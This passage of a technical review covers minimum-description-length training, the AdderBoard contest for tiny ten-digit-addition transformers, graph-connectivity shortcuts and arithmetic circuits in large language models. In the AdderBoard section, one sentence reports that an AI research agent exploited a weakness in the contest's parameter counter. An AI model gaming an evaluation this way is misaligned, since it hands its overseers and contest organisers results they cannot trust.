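Minimizing description length did not always preserve the exact solution either. For Dyck-2, the architecture search replaced the exact network with a flawed one that was 252 bits shorter and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so the total description length fell. A larger training set would increase the number of bits added by the errors but not the number needed for the weights, so with enough data the exact network should have the shorter total description. In the English fragment, the selected network assigned zero probability to a valid symbol. Abudy and colleagues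 ran each setting with only one random seed, so it is hard to know how typical these cases are.

### Starting gradient descent at exact networks

Gradient descent needs smooth activation functions, and Abudy and colleagues had suitable starting networks for only three languages. They trained these for 1,000 epochs with Adam, using a penalty strength of 1. They couldn't use description length as a penalty.

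| Language | Gap at the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every run moved away from the starting network and had a larger gap afterward, which supports the claim that the starting networks are not minima of these objectives. But the changes were small. For $a^n b^n$ with L1, the sum of absolute weights fell by only about 1%, as expected with a learning rate of 0.0001. The results show which way training pushes an exact network, but not where it would stop.

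They also don't look much like overfitting. For Dyck-1, both penalties made predictions worse on the training strings too, by a little over 1%. At this strength, the penalties outweighed the fit to the data, and weaker ones might have worsened predictions less.

The description lengths rose much more than the gaps. The $a^n b^n$ network went from about 274 bits to more than 5,500, even without a penalty. Much of this increase comes from the code, which writes each weight as a fraction. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.5001 makes its fraction far longer but barely changes what the network computes. A code that allowed harmless rounding would better show whether training had made the network more complicated.

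### A description length with a gradient

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent can optimize. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of one fixed value. Training adjusts these distributions, written β, along with a reference distribution α that groups of weights share. The total length is

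$$\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[\log_2 p(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs}, \theta)\big].$$

The first term measures, in bits, how far the weights' distributions depart from the reference. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions adds few bits, just as a number that can be rounded has a shorter description. The reference is a mixture of several bell curves, so weights also add few bits if they cluster around a few shared values. Both terms change smoothly, so the objective has a gradient.

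Shaw and colleagues prove that, as the transformers get larger, the minimum of such an objective is at most a fixed number of bits above the length achievable with the best computer program. Like Musat's theorem, this result describes the minimum and doesn't guarantee that training finds it.

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. They built an exact solution with a compiler that translates a program into transformer weights. The program flips a running parity bit at one position per layer, so it needs more layers for longer strings, unlike Chiang and Cholak's two-layer construction. The network had 42 layers, enough for the test strings. They replaced layer normalization with a tanh function, which the compiler could be adapted to handle.

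| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy | Not applicable | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution does far better on the objective than the network trained from random weights, with a total about 3,200 times smaller. The trained network also does worse than guessing 50% for every string, which would take about 100,000 bits for the labels and almost none for the weights. Replacing Adam with SGD didn't help, because the resulting network failed to fit even the training strings.

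To investigate the failure, Shaw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to copy four bits. A hand-set solution needed 99 bits in total, while the best run from random weights needed 337. The hand-set solution's reference distribution had several narrow peaks at the values the weights used. During training, the distribution collapsed into a single broad peak, so precise weights took more bits to encode. They suggest that this collapse may also explain the parity result, but they did not test a remedy. They also tried only a few kinds of starting distribution, so other starting points or optimizers might succeed.

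### Objective or search

Lan and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the failure on $a^n b^n$ comes from the objective, and that more training, more data or a wider search over settings would not fix it. Abudy and colleagues argue the same for their six languages. But Shaw and colleagues found that an objective that strongly favors the exact solution was not enough for the search to find it. These results are compatible, because an exact network can score badly under the objective on one task, while on another the search can miss a network that scores well.

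For the LSTM penalized with L1 or L2, the exact network has a higher loss than the trained one, so the problem is the objective. With description length as the objective, the exact network has the lower loss on Dyck-2 in 2021 and on parity in 2025, so the problem there is the search. Starting from an exact network tests only whether it is stable under an objective, not whether training would reach it from random weights.

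The outcome also depends on whether the task's answers are random. The next symbol in $a^n b^n$ is partly random, so a network can always lower its training loss by fitting chance patterns in a finite sample. The correct answer for parity is never random. In Shaw and colleagues' table, the compiled network needs 0 bits for the parity labels and the network trained with plain cross-entropy needs 25, so the compiled solution is better even under the ordinary objective. The answers in modular addition aren't random either, and weight decay usually helps training find a general solution to that task.

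More data should reduce the problem of fitting accidents in the $a^n b^n$ training strings, but slowly. With these probabilities, ten times as many strings raise the largest n in the training set by only about 6 or 7. The amount of data can also limit learning on tasks without randomness. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* considers an idealized learner that can check every formula up to a given size against the training strings. The number of examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with k for parity on strings with at most k ones, but only as a power of k for checking whether a string contains more than k ones. These are upper limits on the data needed, but they assume a perfect search, so a better optimizer alone might not make parity easy to learn.

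## Ten-digit addition: the smallest hand-set and the smallest trained transformers

For ordinary addition, dozens of people have competed to build the smallest network, either by setting its weights by hand or by training it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos started the contest, AdderBoard, in early 2026 after he asked two AI coding agents, with the same prompt, to train the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers. Their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

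An entry must add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999 and get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The test script also includes ten edge cases, such as long carries. The network must have at least one attention layer and write its answer one token at a time, using code that would work just as well for a different task. Papailiopoulos keeps one table for weights set analytically and another for weights learned by a general training algorithm.

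As of 16 April 2026, the leading hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the leading trained entry had 62. Both scored 100%. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a report written with the AI model Claude, describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. It dates from March, but the April table lists only Zarechnev's earlier 67-parameter network. In October, *Infinity Machine* (2026) reported that an AI research agent had designed a 5-parameter network in eight minutes, and that it also scored 100%. In its next session, the agent exploited a weakness in the parameter counter.

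### A hand-set network that reads its own output

Number the columns from 0, starting at the units. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the digits in column i and $c_i$ is the carry into it, the answer digit is

$$z_i = (x_i + y_i + c_i) \bmod 10,$$

and the next carry is 1 if $x_i + y_i + c_i$ is at least 10.

*Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)*, by the GitHub user Arch222, describes a hand-set network that adds two ten-digit numbers with one layer and 22 parameters. The network reads both numbers units first and writes the answer in the same order. The input has 24 tokens: a zero, the ten digits of x, two zeros, the ten digits of y, and another zero.

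With this layout, when the network is about to write $z_i$, $x_i$ is always 22 tokens back and $y_i$ is 10 back. The digits of the previous column are 23 and 11 back. The network has four attention heads, one for each of these distances. It uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so attention scores depend on distance. The extra zeros stand in for missing digits at the two ends of the sum.

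The MLP then works out the carry from the previous column and the digit the network has just written. Let

$$D = x_{i-1} + y_{i-1} - z_{i-1}.$$

Without a carry out of the previous column, D is 0 or −1. With one, it is 10 or 9, because the written digit is 10 lower than the column's total. The formulas below are an illustration that fits the design's four hidden units, not a copy of its weights. Two ReLU units compute the carry, and two more determine whether the current column reaches 10:

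$$c_i = \text{ReLU}(D) - \text{ReLU}(D-1), \qquad o_i = \frac{\text{ReLU}(u-9) - \text{ReLU}(u-9.9)}{0.9},$$

where $u = x_i + y_i + D/10$. The answer digit is $x_i + y_i + c_i - 10\,o_i$. The table follows 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry crosses every column.

| Column | Digits | D | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 + 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
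| 2 to 9 | 9 + 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 + 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, the network compares the result with the embedding of each digit and outputs the best match. This comparison can use the same parabola as the scalar network for modular addition. The embeddings also include a large constant entry, which makes RMSNorm divide every vector by almost the same number.

The digit written below a 9 and a 0 shows whether there was a carry, which the 9 and 0 alone don't determine. It is 9 if there was no carry and 0 if there was. The network therefore needs to look back only one column, however long the chain, just as a transformer that writes down running parities needs only the last parity and the new bit. The 5-parameter design in *Infinity Machine* also passes carries through its output. But Arch222's weights work only for numbers of up to ten digits, because the distances depend on the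 layout.

### A hand-set network that holds the whole sum

A design with 36 parameters avoids carries. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a blog post by the designer, explains how the model stores the sum as a single number and writes the highest digit first.

In the first layer, attention scores fall linearly with distance, at a rate that makes the weight ten times smaller for each token further away. This gives every digit its place value. The second layer multiplies each digit by its place value and averages the results to get a running total, then subtracts the digits already written. The network then picks the largest digit that doesn't exceed what is left, except in the last place, where it rounds.

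This requires at least eleven accurate decimal digits, and 32-bit numbers have only about seven. The closest 32-bit number to 9,999,999,999 is 10,000,000,000, so a 32-bit version would get even the first digit wrong. The network therefore uses 64-bit numbers. Its designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this solution, partly because almost nobody trains at that precision and partly because the solution's very large logits would probably make training unstable. No training experiment supports this, but the argument about precision is strong, because gradient descent would have to get the place values right to about one part in ten billion before the last digits came out correctly.

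### The trained network with 57 parameters

Zarechnev's network has one layer, one attention head and two hidden MLP units. The vector at each position has five entries, two for the digit and three for its position. Like Arch222's design, the network reads and writes the ones digit first.

The model places the ten digits on an arc of a circle. Three learned numbers set the radius, the starting angle and the step between digits. After training, the radius is 11.07 and each digit is about 7.7 degrees from the next, so the arc covers 69.3 degrees.

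Matching digits of x and y have the same position vector, and attention depends only on position, so the head gives them equal weight. Queries and keys come from the same matrix, but a learned rotation of 28 degrees makes them differ. Without it, attention scores would be symmetric, and the head could not consistently attend one column ahead of the digit just written. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, a page about the predecessor, explains that averaging two digits can add them because one coordinate of the arc rises with the digit, so the average of that coordinate indicates the sum.

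The arc's shape suits this well. Measured along the line joining its ends, the steps between neighboring digits range from 0.115 to 0.134 of the radius. All pairs that sum to 9 have the same average coordinate on this line, and no pair that sums to 10 overlaps with them. On a full circle, the coordinate would rise and then fall, so its average would not indicate the sum. The need to add the digits explains the short arc better than Zarechnev's claim that the circular layout is close to ideal for telling ten digits apart. That claim would be true of digits spaced evenly around the whole circle, but for a vector of a given length pointing at the right digit, the arc makes the gap to the next logit about 21 times smaller than even spacing would.

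To save parameters, the attention output passes through a matrix of rank one, so at each step the head can contribute only a single number times a fixed vector. That number must combine any information about an earlier column with information about the current one. The hand-set formula for u does something similar when it adds a tenth of D to the current digits. This account of the trained models is inferred from their architecture, not measured from their weights.

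In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the head reads 9 and 1 in the units column and 9 and 0 in each of the next nine. The average of 9 and 0 equals that of 4 and 5, so the MLP needs other information to determine whether the answer is 9 or 0. Its two hidden units detect the carry. With only one hidden unit, the network got about 60% of the digits right.

Zarechnev gives two accounts of how the network gets its carries. In the introduction, he claims that a one-layer transformer can't pass carries through its earlier output and has to work them out from the input. But this network writes the lowest digit first, so the lower digits are already available when it writes each new one. The claim would be true if it wrote the highest digit first. In a later section, he says that the 57-parameter network does pass carries through its output, unlike its predecessors.

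The change seems to have come from weight tying, or using the same weights for several purposes. One matrix of ten weights turns digits into attention values, returns the MLP's output to the residual stream, and helps compute the final logits. Tying saved ten parameters compared with the previous network. It also led to very different normalization weights, so it did more than compress the existing solution.

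### How rare long carries are

Two random digits have a 10% chance of summing to 9, in which case an incoming carry passes through to the next column. They have a 45% chance of summing to 10 or more, which produces a new carry. One can calculate from these probabilities how often a carry has to cross several columns that sum to 9.

| Columns crossed in a row | Share of random ten-digit sums | Expected in 10,000 sums |
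|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 35% | 3,500 |
| At least 2 | 3.6% | 360 |
| At least 3 | 0.3% | 32 |
| At least 4 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 9 | 0.000000045% | 0.0000045 |

A network that uses only the three columns below each digit would therefore get about 99.7% of random sums right. It could also fail all ten edge cases and still qualify for AdderBoard. The 99% threshold does not require a complete addition algorithm, although the leading entries get every test sum right.

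*181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) estimates that a small convolutional design would need about ten parameters to reach 99.5% accuracy if each digit depended on three columns with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. By the calculation above, this is the accuracy per digit. About 3.6% of whole sums would contain a mistake, so the design would miss the threshold.

Liu's trained version needed 181 parameters and learned weights in roughly those proportions. Liu says it is larger because weights that differ this much are hard to learn and because ReLU neurons can become permanently inactive during training. The trained version isn't directly comparable with AdderBoard's entries because it replaces attention with convolution, which combines neighboring positions using fixed weights.

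### What made training succeed

Zarechnev's training program initially drew 80% of its examples from sums with many carries. An earlier version removed these sums when accuracy rose above a threshold. Accuracy then fell, the program brought them back, and the cycle repeated. The new version reduced their share to zero on a fixed schedule between steps 15,000 and 45,000. Training also began with short numbers. The 57-parameter network learned to add at about step 44,000 of 60,000, and the whole run took around five minutes.

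Zarechnev reports that these changes raised the success rate from about 10% of random seeds to 100%, based on three successful runs of a 74-parameter network. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of three successes in a row would be only 0.1%, so the improvement is probably real. But at a true rate of 50% the chance would be one in eight, so the results don't establish a rate near 100%. The share of carry-heavy sums, the schedule and the number of parameters (from 75 to 74) also all changed at once in this comparison. For the 67- and 57-parameter networks, Zarechnev's code repository lists one successful seed each. Zarechnev describes the project there as weekend work rather than a real scientific paper.

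The low success rate also makes it harder to interpret Zarechnev's tests of constraints. For example, a shared normalization weight failed when each vector had six entries but worked with five. Zarechnev concludes that such constraints have to be tested again at each size. But if only one seed in ten succeeds, there is a 59% chance that five runs all fail even when the constraint does no harm.

Keeping the architecture fixed makes the effect of training easier to isolate. In *Curriculum Pretraining Enables 10-Digit Addition for a 296-Parameter GPT with 99% Accuracy*, Sanyal (2026) trained the same small transformer in two ways, with five seeds each. Networks trained only on ten-digit sums did not reliably stay above 97% accuracy, while those first trained on sums of two to ten digits exceeded 99%. The task is easier than AdderBoard's because the transformer receives each pair of digits already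 aligned. The extra training stage also added 100,000 steps and 10,000 examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

Sanyal argues that training on long sums is hard because a mistake in the last digit could come from any earlier carry, and the influence of distant digits shrinks exponentially. But distant digits affect very few answers. For random sums, looking back two columns gives 96.4% accuracy and looking back three gives 99.7%. These are close to Sanyal's results without and with the extra stage, so the shorter sums in that stage may have helped the network look back one more column. Sorting the network's mistakes by carry length would test this.

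### Weight decay and the sudden rise in accuracy

Weight decay played a smaller part here than in modular addition. The 62-parameter network at the top of the April table used Adam without it. Zarechnev's 74-parameter network needed a decay that changed during training, while the two smaller ones used a constant value of 0.01. In modular addition, weight decay helps remove a memorizing circuit. A network this small has almost no room for one, because 57 parameters of 32 bits each could hold the answers to about 50 sums at most.

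Zarechnev nevertheless describes the training as grokking, because the share of completely correct answers jumps from near zero to above 90% within a few thousand steps. But at the start of the jump, the network gets only 50% to 70% of digits right, so it has not yet fitted its training examples. The scoring also exaggerates the jump, because steady improvement per digit can look sudden when only complete answers count. If mistakes were independent, 70% accuracy per digit would give a correct eleven-digit answer 2% of the time, and 99% would give one 90% of the time.

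### What the parameter counts leave out

AdderBoard counts each distinct learned or hand-set parameter once, however many times the network uses it. It does not count fixed position encodings. When a formula generates many weights from a few numbers, it counts only those few numbers, so part of the solution can be in the code without adding to the count.

The 36-parameter network has 95 nonzero weights, but the total of 36 excludes connections that copy a value unchanged and includes each repeated value only once. Another version, in the code collection *TinyAdder*, reaches 9 by removing more duplicates and generating the digits 0 to 9 with a built-in function. Its author admits that this stretches the rules. Description length would be a stricter measure because it would include the instructions for building the weights and the number of digits in each one.

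Zarechnev also saved parameters by fixing the position vectors. The 74-parameter network had learned four numbers that determine these vectors. In the next network, Zarechnev fixed all four at round values, some close to the learned ones, so they no longer counted as parameters. A second contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, counts frozen parameters and most other stored constants, though it also counts shared weights only once. Under that rule, the four position constants and six other numbers fixed at zero could raise the total from 57 to 67.

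The trained networks also benefited from earlier solutions. Zarechnev started from someone else's 242-parameter architecture and shrank it in twelve steps, often after inspecting the trained weights for unused or similar parts. The rotation that separates queries from keys came from a hand-set network. Training found all 57 weights from random starting values, but not the architecture that made so few weights sufficient.

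Zarechnev estimates that a network that has to learn the solution needs 1.43 times as many parameters as one set by hand, based on a trained network with 57 parameters and a hand-set one with 40. The ratio rises to 5.7 with the 10-parameter entry and 11.4 with the 5-parameter design. None of these estimates is reliable, because each compares the smallest networks found so far in two categories. Early in the contest, several participants saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but trained networks have since become more than ten times smaller.

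Papailiopoulos says hand-set networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to discover them. This is plausible, but the two tables don't test it, since their leading entries also use different architectures. Training the 10-parameter architecture from random weights would be a more direct test. If training failed, comparing the trained network's loss with the hand-set network's would help show why. AdderBoard only requires the correct digit to have the highest logit, so a winning hand-set network may still have a high training loss.

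### What a larger one-layer network learned

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that nobody had tried to make small. They trained it mainly on five-digit sums, using fewer than two million of the ten billion possible questions. The model wrote the leftmost digit of each answer first.

Quirke and Barez found that the network calculates each answer digit separately. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries. A second head determines whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. A third determines whether the tens column produces a carry. The MLP then combines the three heads' results, which have ten, three and two possible values respectively. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorized all 60 combinations, but they did not test this directly.

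They checked each head's role by replacing its output with its average. On sums without carries, replacing the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing either of the others raised it to only 0.08.

This method can carry across one column that sums to 9, but not across two. The published procedure gives 0 for 445 + 555 instead of 1,000. The thousands digit needs a carry that starts in the units, but the network computes that digit using columns only as far back as the tens. Quirke and Barez confirmed that the loss was high on such sums, even after making them more common in the training data. A second network with a different seed and optimizer had the same weakness.

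They suggest that the network lacked the capacity for both common and rare carries, so training favored the common ones. The order of the digits probably matters more than size, since far smaller networks handle long carries. A network that writes the units first can determine each carry from its previous output, but one that writes the highest digit first must determine the carry before it writes the lower digits. In random five-digit sums, a carry has to cross two or more columns only about 1.3% of the time, so ignoring these cases adds little to the training loss.

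One layer should still be able to represent the full algorithm for five digits. A head could give each column a tenth of the weight of the next higher column, as in the 36-parameter design, and 32-bit numbers are precise enough to store the result. The MLP would then have to respond to very small differences in the result, which requires large weights. Deeper networks do not need this precision. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that most of its addition models, with two or three layers, exceed 99.999% accuracy and can handle long carries.

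## Heuristics in place of algorithms: graph connectivity and arithmetic in language models

Quirke and Barez's network failed on long carries, which are rare in random sums. A transformer can also learn an unreliable rule because its training data contain too many hard examples. Ye and colleagues studied this on the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, which has a known exact algorithm.

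### How attention layers search a graph

A graph consists of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of links leads from one to the other. The network receives the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 in every diagonal entry, which lets a walk along the links stay at a node for a step. The entry of $A^k$ in row i and column j then counts the walks of k steps from node i to node j. It is positive exactly when a path of at most k links joins the two nodes, so the positive entries of a high enough power of A mark all the connected pairs.

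Most of the theory concerns a simplified transformer, which has no MLPs and places each layer's output beside the residual stream instead of adding it. For a graph with n nodes, the network computes

$$h_0 = [\,I,\; A\,], \qquad h_\ell = \Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big)\,h_{\ell-1}\Big],$$

where I is the identity matrix and the brackets place matrices side by side. At the end, the network adds up all the n × n blocks. A positive total in row i and column j means "connected".

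Setting every $W_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives a hand-constructed solution. If the stream contains $A^m$, the next layer multiplies three copies of it to produce $A^{3m}$. Two nodes have a positive attention score if some node lies within $m$ links of both, so each node attends to nodes up to $2m$ links away. The values of those nodes cover another $m$ links, for a total of $3m$. One layer therefore covers distances up to 3, two layers up to 9, and $L$ layers up to $3^L$.

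For example, a graph might consist of a chain of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, and a separate node 6. With one layer, the output is $I + A + (I + A + A^2 + A^3)/6$. The table shows the calculation for node 1.

| Node | Distance from node 1 | Walks of 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
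| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Not connected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network finds node 4 but can't distinguish node 5, which is connected to node 1, from node 6, which isn't. A second layer would fix this.

Ye and colleagues define a graph's diameter as the largest distance between any two connected nodes. They prove that no nonnegative weights let L layers solve every graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. If the network never gives a positive attention score to two unconnected nodes, information travels only along links, and its reach at most triples at each layer. If the network makes such a mistake on some graph, a limited number of nodes cause it. Keeping those nodes and joining the others into a chain of $3^L + 1$ links gives a graph of the required diameter on which the mistake remains. The proof needs enough spare nodes for the chain, and 23 nodes in total are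 enough for two layers.

Trained networks had the same limit, even when their weights could be negative. Simplified transformers with two layers were at least 99% accurate for connected pairs up to 9 links apart, and those with three layers for pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links.

### Counting links instead of following them

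The standard transformer was trained on 20-node graphs in which each pair of nodes was linked at random with a probability of 8%. Training used a billion graphs, each only once, out of more than $10^{57}$ possible ones, so the model couldn't rely on memorization. On new random graphs, it got every pair right in almost every graph.

It then failed on almost every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Connected nodes in these graphs are at most 9 edges apart, so two layers should be enough. It also failed on two separate groups of ten nodes in which every node is linked to all the others in its group, even though the adjacency matrix is already the correct answer there. Adding layers and searching over training settings didn't help.

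To find out what such networks learn, Ye and colleagues used the fact that the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. They prove that if a layer of the simplified transformer has nonnegative weights and treats all nodes alike, its weights must have the form

$$W_\ell = P_\ell \otimes I + Q_\ell \otimes J,$$

where J is a matrix of ones and ⊗ means that each entry of the small matrix P or Q multiplies a whole copy of I or J. The part with I passes information only between nodes in the same connected group and builds up powers of A. The part with J first adds up each node's entries, which amounts to counting its links, and then multiplies the counts for the two nodes.

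This global part therefore predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many links. The rule often works on random graphs, because nodes with many links tend to belong to the same large group. It fails on the two fully linked groups, where each of the 20 nodes has nine links, so every pair gets the same score. The two chains are also a problem, since link counts don't indicate which chain a node belongs to.

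### How the training graphs select the solution

Both parts of the weights can raise the score of a connected pair, but only the global part can raise the score of an unconnected one. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability the network gives to nodes i and j being connected, and let $D_{ij}$ be how much their score rises as the global part grows. The slope of the average loss with respect to the global part is proportional to

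$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Big].$$

Training shrinks the global part when the slope is positive and grows it when the slope is negative. The fraction gives most weight to connected pairs that the network still gets wrong. It is 99 when $p_{ij}$ is 0.01 and about 0.01 when $p_{ij}$ is 0.99.

Early in training, the network gives most connected pairs a low probability, so both parts grow. If every connected pair is within $3^L$ links, the local part soon leads the network to give them all a high probability. The fractions for these pairs then fall toward zero, so the false connections dominate the slope and the global part shrinks.

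The local part can't raise the score of a connected pair more than $3^L$ links apart. Without the global part, the network would keep giving this pair a probability near zero, and the pair's fraction would stay large. If $D_{ij}$ is the same for every pair, one connected pair with a probability of 0.01 outweighs 98 unconnected pairs. If the data contain enough of these distant connected pairs, training keeps the link-counting rule.

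So the training objective favors the rule. The exact algorithm gives a probability of zero to a connected pair beyond its reach, which would make its cross-entropy infinite without the small minimum probability that the proof adds. Removing graphs with such pairs lets the exact algorithm bring the loss as close to zero as desired by making its scores larger.

The formal result is narrower than this account. It assumes that the weights are nonnegative and start in the two-part form, and it averages over all possible random graphs instead of a finite sample. It also assumes that the false connections outweigh the missed ones wherever training converges. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Ye and colleagues don't prove that any particular collection of graphs meets the condition, so the evidence that restricting the data works comes mainly from experiments.

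### Experiments with restricted data

In a one-layer simplified transformer trained on eight-node graphs, the local and global parts of the weights both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, after which the global part shrank but didn't disappear. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs with a diameter of 3 or less, the local part accounted for nearly all of the squared weights.

Making the training graphs even easier made the results worse. With a maximum diameter of 2, the network handled the shorter of two test chains but not the longer one, and with a maximum of 4 it did poorly on both. Training therefore needs graphs at the limit and a restriction on those beyond it. With a few graphs beyond the limit, the network still got every test chain right as long as the local part had more than roughly 90% of the squared weights.

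The standard two-layer transformer also improved when trained only on graphs with a diameter of 9 or less. It generalized to the two chains and did better on the two fully linked groups. Weight decay can't have contributed much, because at the settings used it would shrink a weight with no gradient by less than 1% over the million training steps.

| Finding | Simplified transformer | Standard transformer |
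|---|---|---|
| L layers reach distance $3^L$ and no further | Proved for nonnegative weights, observed for two and three layers | Observed for two layers |
| Weights split into a local and a global part | Proved for layers that treat all nodes alike, observed approximately | Not established |
| Graphs beyond the limit strengthen the link-counting rule | Proved under further assumptions, observed for one layer | Inferred from the change in accuracy |
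| Training within the limit improves generalization | Observed | Observed for two layers |

The "standard" transformer also used ReLU instead of softmax in its attention layers, so these results may not fully apply to the usual softmax design.

### Many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers can't easily retrain one on a different selection of sums, but they can examine the circuits of a trained model. The exact algorithm is also less obvious for arithmetic than for graphs. Meta's Llama3-8B, for example, has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that people use to add in columns.

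Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations. To find which components affected the answer, they replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

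In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. With everything outside this circuit replaced by average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by comparing the right answer's logit with the highest logit. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

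They then recorded how each important neuron responded to pairs of numbers up to 300, and compared the pairs that activated it most with the pairs that fit a simple rule. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or to two identical numbers. A neuron matched a rule if the two sets of pairs overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

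Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of several plausible answers, and the right answer gets the largest total increase. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for a remainder of 2 after division by 3 leaves only 158. This combination is an illustration, but they tested for each kind of rule in it.

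Experiments that removed neurons support the idea that the model uses these rules. When the researchers removed all neurons matching one rule, accuracy on prompts where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. Removing neurons that matched several of the rules for a prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important neurons.

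In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so missing rules don't explain the model's mistakes. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer than the matching neurons did in the correct cases.

Pythia's training checkpoints showed no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. On average, the heuristics present at the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints. This differs from modular addition, where a general circuit replaces a memorizing one. But Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B, so its history may not show how an accurate model learns.

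Classifying a neuron as a heuristic also doesn't explain how the network computes the information the neuron relies on. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 8 must receive information about the sum's last digit, which the network has to compute somehow.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose an explanation of that step. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, much as small transformers use waves in modular addition. Kantamneni's post about the paper adds that the representation also has a linear component, which grows steadily with the number. Together, the periodic and linear components form a helix.

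The linear component is needed because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. The table shows how the components would combine for 36 + 59, using the angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues found.

| Component | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Overall size |
| Circle of 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, with neighbors 3.6° apart |
| Circle of 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Last digit 5, with neighbors 36° apart |
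| Circle of 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| Circle of 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |

The line alone would give the answer if it were exact, but the short circles separate neighboring answers much more clearly, as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to a model's internal representation of a number, replaced the original with the fit, and checked whether the model still favored the right answer. A helix with four circles has nine coefficients, so they compared it with other fits of similar size, including a ninth-degree polynomial. On Pythia and Llama, the helix and a version without the linear component did better than the others for most sizes of fit.

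An accompanying post also reports that removing the helix from the representation hurts addition about as much as removing the whole representation. On some other tasks, the helix did worse than a general-purpose fit of the same size, so it probably leaves out information that the models use for those tasks.

The evidence is weaker for how the models combine two helices. A helix for a + b fits the representation at the last position, as expected if the models add the angles, but the results are less convincing for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, and note that its neurons look different from GPT-J's. They suspect the difference comes from Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input together and so could multiply waves more directly than GPT-J's MLPs can, but they didn't test whether this happens.

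### Approximate size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a third account, of how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They traced how the model's internal features affected one another during an addition problem and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit.

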